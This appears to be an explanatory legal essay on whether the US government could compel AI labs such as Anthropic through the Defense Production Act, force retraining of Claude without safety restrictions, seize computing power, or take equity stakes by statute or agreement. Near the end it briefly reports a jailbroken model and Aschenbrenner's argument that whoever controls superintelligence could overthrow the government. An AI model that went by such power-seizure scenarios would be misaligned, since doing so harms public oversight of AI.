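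### Priority access

Because the government never issued its DPA order, no court has had to decide what Title I allows it to demand of an AI lab. The smallest demand would be for priority service. Suppose the Pentagon orders the same Claude that other customers buy, on the same terms, but wants its requests handled first when capacity runs short. The rated-order power plainly covers this. Rozenshtein calls that power the act's workhorse and notes that the government already uses it to buy software and computing services.

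A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, lets a company refuse a rated order if it is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or if the buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or ...". Neither ground would apply to an order for the standard version of Claude on standard terms. A First Amendment objection would also be weak, because the order changes when the company serves a customer without changing the product. But priority access would not have helped Hegseth, who already had Claude and wanted different terms.

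### Claude without the two restrictions

Hegseth demanded the same model under a contract without the red-line restrictions. Whether the act allows this depends largely on whether those restrictions are part of the product.

The government would say that removing the limits does not change the product, because the weights and abilities stay the same and only the contract changes. The evidence in Lin's case supports this, since Anthropic's restrictions on military use were purely contractual and the company had no technical means of enforcing them or seeing how the Pentagon used the model. Anthropic would answer that it sells a service with limits and offers nobody a Claude without them. It could add that its usage policy prohibits uses Claude is not ready for, which makes the limits look more like a safety rating than a payment term.

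If the restrictions are part of the product, the government needs the power to order a product the company does not sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, reports in passages Rozenshtein quotes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can compel contracts for products a company does not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, because a power that broad "ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it is not. The major questions doctrine also supports his view, but it has less force here than in the tariff case because Congress obviously meant the DPA to allow some compulsion.

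If the restrictions are only terms of sale, Anthropic could cite the regulation's clause on a seller's regular terms. That defense is weak because the Commerce Department, which the president controls, can direct otherwise. The government could also avoid the clause by using the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees but thinks the broad allocation language favors the government. That seems right for a demand that doesn't involve changing the model.

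The First Amendment would probably not protect the company here. The order would not change what Claude produces, so the natural objection is retaliation, the claim Anthropic won in California. Lin treated Anthropic's statements about the red lines, including those it made in negotiations, as protected speech. But the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Under that reasoning, an official who issued a DPA order without attacking the company on social media would have a good chance of defeating a retaliation claim.

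A company that defied the order would risk criminal penalties, so Bullock expects it to comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. Anthropic did not give in, but other labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

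### A retrained model

The Pentagon could go further and order Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions. The government could argue that retraining is a service Anthropic is capable of performing, so the act's power to compel contracts covers it. The strongest support for this argument in the act's text is its definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item.

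This looks much more like an order for a new product, which Baker thinks the act does not clearly authorize. His objection is stronger because Anthropic, as Lin found, cannot patch a model like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. The regulation's exception for items a company does not supply would then apply, unless the Commerce Department overrode it. The government can fairly reply that Anthropic already tailors models to its needs, since it makes Claude Gov for national security users. But tailoring a product for a willing customer is very different from removing protections that the maker thinks necessary.

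Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to confer that authority. The government would have a stronger legal basis under the DPA, which expressly lets it compel production, than the FBI had under the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in court procedure. But a judge might be just as reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

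Forced retraining also raises the most serious First Amendment objection. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, the order would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. No court has settled whether it covers training an AI model. A judge might not need to decide, because doubt about whether the order is constitutional is another reason to read an unclear statute narrowly. The lab would probably win this case.

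### All of a lab's computing power

A president might demand a lab's computing power instead of its model. He could order that all of it go to a government project, such as a crash program to build a more capable system. Labs rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, so he might address the order to a cloud company, and the lab would lose the capacity it rents.

Rozenshtein does not discuss this demand, but his reading of the allocation power applies to it. The president may allocate "facilities" to whatever extent he thinks necessary, and the word describes a data center well. Baker thinks the power's wording is the kind that government lawyers slip into bills "when no one is watching". The regulation on refusing rated orders would be little help to a company, because an allocation is not a rated order. During the Korean War the government used the power to divide aluminum, copper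 and other materials between military and civilian producers. During the pandemic the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies. Baker has found that presidents have otherwise barely used it since Korea. Courts have therefore had little occasion to set its limits.

*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes another hurdle. Before using Title I, a president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the normal civilian market. These conditions suit control of a whole market better than a single priority order, but an order for all of a lab's computing power comes much closer to market control. With advanced chips in short supply, a president could probably make both findings. The lab might reply that the findings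 do not fit computing power because it is a service rather than a material, but this argument could free the president from having to make them.

The 1953 lapse of the requisition power gives the lab a better argument. If the government uses every machine for as long as it likes, the owner keeps little more than legal title. Truman's seizure also left the steel companies in their shareholders' hands. A court could find that total, open-ended allocation amounts to requisition, and hold that Congress let that power expire. The president would then be acting alone, which would leave the order in a weak legal position. A claim on half of the machines for six months would be much easier to defend, because it would resemble the rationing of copper. A free speech objection would carry little weight in either case because the order is about equipment, though a lab that could no longer run its own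 models might try one.

### The expiry date and the House bill

These powers last only as long as Congress keeps renewing the act, which it has been doing for short periods. The DPA lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and was next due to expire on September 30, 2026. Before that date, Congress passed a stopgap funding law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, which became law on September 2 and funds the government through December 11, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

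The stopgap almost certainly extended the DPA. Its text in the Congressional Record has a division of "Authorizing Extensions". The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) August 2 draft of those extensions included a section extending the DPA, and the sections around it ran to December 11. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still directing DPA money to a natural gas pipeline in late October. The act therefore appears to be in force in early December 2026, with only days left. Negotiators had not agreed on a new funding deal by December 7, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*. If the act lapsed, a president who wanted to issue a new Title I order would have to wait for Congress or find another statute.

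The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031, and narrow Title I. A president may now use Title I whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense, provided he makes the required findings. Under the bill, he could use it only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he has declared, or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 on April 15. As of August 13, it had no companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

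The bill would have made Hegseth's threat somewhat harder to carry out, because a dispute over contract terms is not obviously an emergency. But presidents declare national emergencies themselves, as Trump did before imposing his tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill's changes to Title I concern when a president may use these powers and which officials coordinate them, so they would not settle whether he can order a lab to make a product it does not sell.

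## Government ownership of AI labs by act of Congress or by agreement

A president with no clear statute to rely on could ask Congress to pass one, or the labs could agree to give up some of their independence. Most people who expect or want government control of AI have one of these routes in mind.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast and its critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to start the debate. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, to follow soon after, and thought it "an insane proposition" that the government would leave superintelligence to a startup.

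His main reason is military. He thinks superintelligence will probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so officials will treat it more like nuclear weapons than like the internet. He doubts that a private company can protect its model weights from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, and he suggests that this alone may make a government project necessary. He also argues that no chief executive should control such a powerful weapon, and that competing labs might rush past safety problems that a single project could pause to solve.

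Aschenbrenner expects the takeover to look like defense contracting. The labs, cloud companies and government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

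Aschenbrenner's chapter mentions neither the steel case nor the Defense Production Act. His readers and critics supplied the legal argument. His proposal would avoid Truman's mistake of acting without authorization from Congress, because Congress would fund the project and the companies would join by contract. He does not explain what would happen if a lab refused to merge.

Other AI policy researchers answered in 2024 that a full takeover was unlikely. They expected soft nationalization, in which the government gains increasing control over a company through contracts, rules, board seats or partial stakes without fully owning it. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built AI into the rest of their businesses, so their labs would be very difficult to separate. Officials would also fear ending the competition that had put American companies ahead. The government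 could get most of what it wanted more cheaply by licensing large training runs, stationing inspectors at the labs, as it does at nuclear plants, or appointing directors, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

The two forecasts are more alike than they look, since Aschenbrenner says his project need not involve literal nationalization. They differ mainly over whether the labs end up in one organization, and so far his critics have been closer to right. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump called it only "morally binding". The accord falls far short of a merger, but Aschenbrenner's forecast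 has until 2028 to come true.

### The ownership proposals of 2026

The largest proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares, on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The companies would receive nothing in return. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business so that the tax fell only on AI. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

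Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could begin by paying every American more than $1,000 a year. A half share worth $7 trillion implies companies worth about $14 trillion, so the $7 trillion figure must cover much more than OpenAI and Anthropic. The payments look doubtful because the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends while admitting that many AI companies make no profit. Control is a more realistic aim. A shareholder with half the votes in a company can block almost any proposal put to shareholders, but needs at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

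President Trump has talked about ownership without proposing a law. On June 5 he said the government might take stakes in AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." He did not say how large the stakes would be or what the government would pay.

By early July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5 percent of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Offers US Government a $42 Billion Slice of Itself* (2026) values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation, and reports that chief executive Sam Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to contribute similar stakes. Altman had been pitching the idea privately well before Sanders announced his bill, so it was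 not simply an attempt to preempt Sanders. But the two men want different things from public ownership. A 5 percent stake would give the government a share of the profits and very little control, whereas Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no".

### What Congress would have to pay

The steel case does not bar the Sanders bill or any other takeover that Congress authorizes, because Truman lost for acting without Congress. Congress has previously gone further than Sanders proposes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a federal commission the owner of the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it, with just compensation for anyone who lost property. The government had little to pay for because it had built the main plants itself during the war.

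AI labs belong to private shareholders, so the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause matters much more. The law professor Ilya Somin uses it against Sanders's plan in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*. He argues that stock is private property, and that seizing half of a business is a taking just as seizing half of a house would be. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that a law forcing a landlord to accept a cable box on the roof was a taking. Sanders calls his plan a tax, but Somin thinks this makes no difference because a major purpose of the plan is to control the companies. If the label were enough, he argues, the government could take any house or charity by "taxing" the right to run it.

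The best reply relies on Congress's broad power to tax. Every tax takes property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court said in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that taxes are not takings. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* makes the plan sound like an ordinary tax on a kind of business. On this view, it matters little that the tax is paid in stock. A company could pay by issuing new shares, so no shareholder would have to hand any over, but the company would have to double its number of shares for the government to own half.

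Somin concedes that the boundary between a tax and a taking is sometimes fuzzy. Even so, the reply probably fails for a tax that companies can pay only in stock. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it, 47 percent in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the government could have limited the growers' sales without paying them. A compulsory transfer of half a company's shares looks very similar, although the raisin program was not a tax. Congress could improve its chances by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies choose to pay in stock, but then a company with enough cash could avoid giving the government any shares.

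Winning a takings case would not necessarily get the shares back. If Congress has authorized a taking, courts usually allow it and make the government pay. The steel companies got an injunction because Truman had no authority to take the mills. If Somin is right, the Sanders plan might therefore become a compulsory purchase costing about $7 trillion.

Congress could avoid the constitutional argument by paying market value from the start. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of trading on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Half of the company would cost $875 billion at that price. Half would have cost $750 billion at the offering price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so one day of trading raised the cost by $125 billion. OpenAI was still private,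 with a valuation target of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Half of OpenAI would cost another $625 billion, bringing the total for both companies to $1.5 trillion. The government could not save much by driving share prices down with the threat of a taking, because courts normally disregard price changes that the taking itself causes.

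A temporary seizure would be cheaper, but the government would still owe money. In 1943 it took over coal mines to prevent a strike and held the Pewee Coal Company's mine for more than five months. The company's managers kept running the mine under the American flag, as managers later did at the steel mills. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was a real taking. By five votes to four, it upheld an award of $2,241.26 for losses caused by the government's operation.

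A lab's losses could be much larger, because its customers would move to rivals and might never return. *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) would help the lab claim compensation for those losses. The Army had taken over a laundry during the Second World War, and the Court held that the owner could recover for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant.

### Agreement under pressure

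A stake that a company freely gives away raises no takings problem, which makes agreement attractive to an administration that does not want to pay. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel. Somin objects that the administration has acquired stakes through subsidies and regulatory pressure. He believes such deals are open to legal challenge but less obviously unconstitutional than the Sanders plan.

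A challenge could rest on several grounds. The government generally may not require someone to give up a constitutional right, such as the right to compensation, in return for a benefit. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, which casts doubt on any deal that trades an export license for money or stock. Under the steel case, executive action needs a legal source. The Government Corporation Control Act requires an agency to get specific authorization from Congress before it acquires a corporation to act on the government's behalf. That law would be a serious obstacle to a controlling stake in OpenAI but might not apply to a 5 percent stake.

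However, someone has to bring these objections to court. A company that has signed a deal will rarely sue to undo it, and a taxpayer or rival would struggle to show that the deal injured them personally, as federal courts require.

Asked in October 2026 whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model after the government learned it was jailbroken, meaning that someone had got around its safeguards, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. This is one side's account. ChinaTechNews describes the export ban on Anthropic's top models as temporary.

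Export controls can seriously harm a lab without taking its property. They can cut off its foreign customers. They can also keep some of its employees from working on a model, because the rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The steel case would help the lab very little, since Congress has authorized these controls. The export control statute also exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A lab could still argue that officials were punishing its speech, as Anthropic successfully did in California.

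Michael did not ask for shares, but a lab facing such controls might prefer to give up 5 percent of its stock. ChinaTechNews reports that government intervention in the month before OpenAI's offer included a delay to one of OpenAI's models and the ban on Anthropic's. It is hard to call the offer entirely voluntary under those conditions.

### What a takeover would obtain

The steel mills could make the same steel under any owner. A lab's existing models would also keep working after a takeover, but newer ones would soon overtake them, and the government would need researchers and computing power to build replacements.

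The government has a practical reason to prefer agreement even where the law allows compulsion, because researchers can resign. Steelworkers could too, but there were 600,000 of them, whereas Aschenbrenner puts the core AGI team at a few hundred people. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, bars the government from forcing researchers to stay. Aschenbrenner expects them to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". Researchers who chose to join a national project may put up with this, but they would have much less reason to if the government had just seized their employer. Their bargaining power may not last, though, because Aschenbrenner also expects AI to have automated most lab employees' work by the time superintelligence arrives.

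Computing power is harder to lose, but the lab may not own it. A government that bought half of a lab would gain a say over its contracts with cloud companies but would not own the machines. The larger technical gain would come from combining several companies' computers. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that this alone would probably bring larger training runs forward by about a year, but warns that the estimate may be too optimistic if the project begins during a war, for example over Taiwan. Small stakes in several labs would not produce this gain unless the labs also agreed to pool their machines.

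Some opponents think government control would be dangerous even if it worked. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave Americans with a Chinese-style social credit system. Somin argues that AI companies compete hard for customers, and that a government monopoly would make AI even more dangerous by concentrating power in politicians' hands. He would restrict particular uses of AI, including some in warfare and surveillance, without changing who owns the companies. He also asks Sanders's supporters whether they want Trump, or someone like him, to control the industry. Justice William Douglas raised a similar worry about the steel mills in 1952.

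Aschenbrenner thinks private control would be worse than government control, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He points out that the armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, and that for centuries laws, courts and officers willing to refuse illegal orders have helped to prevent it. This is a good argument against trusting a company's board with superintelligence, but a weaker one for trusting the government, because a president with superintelligence might no longer need officers to carry out orders.
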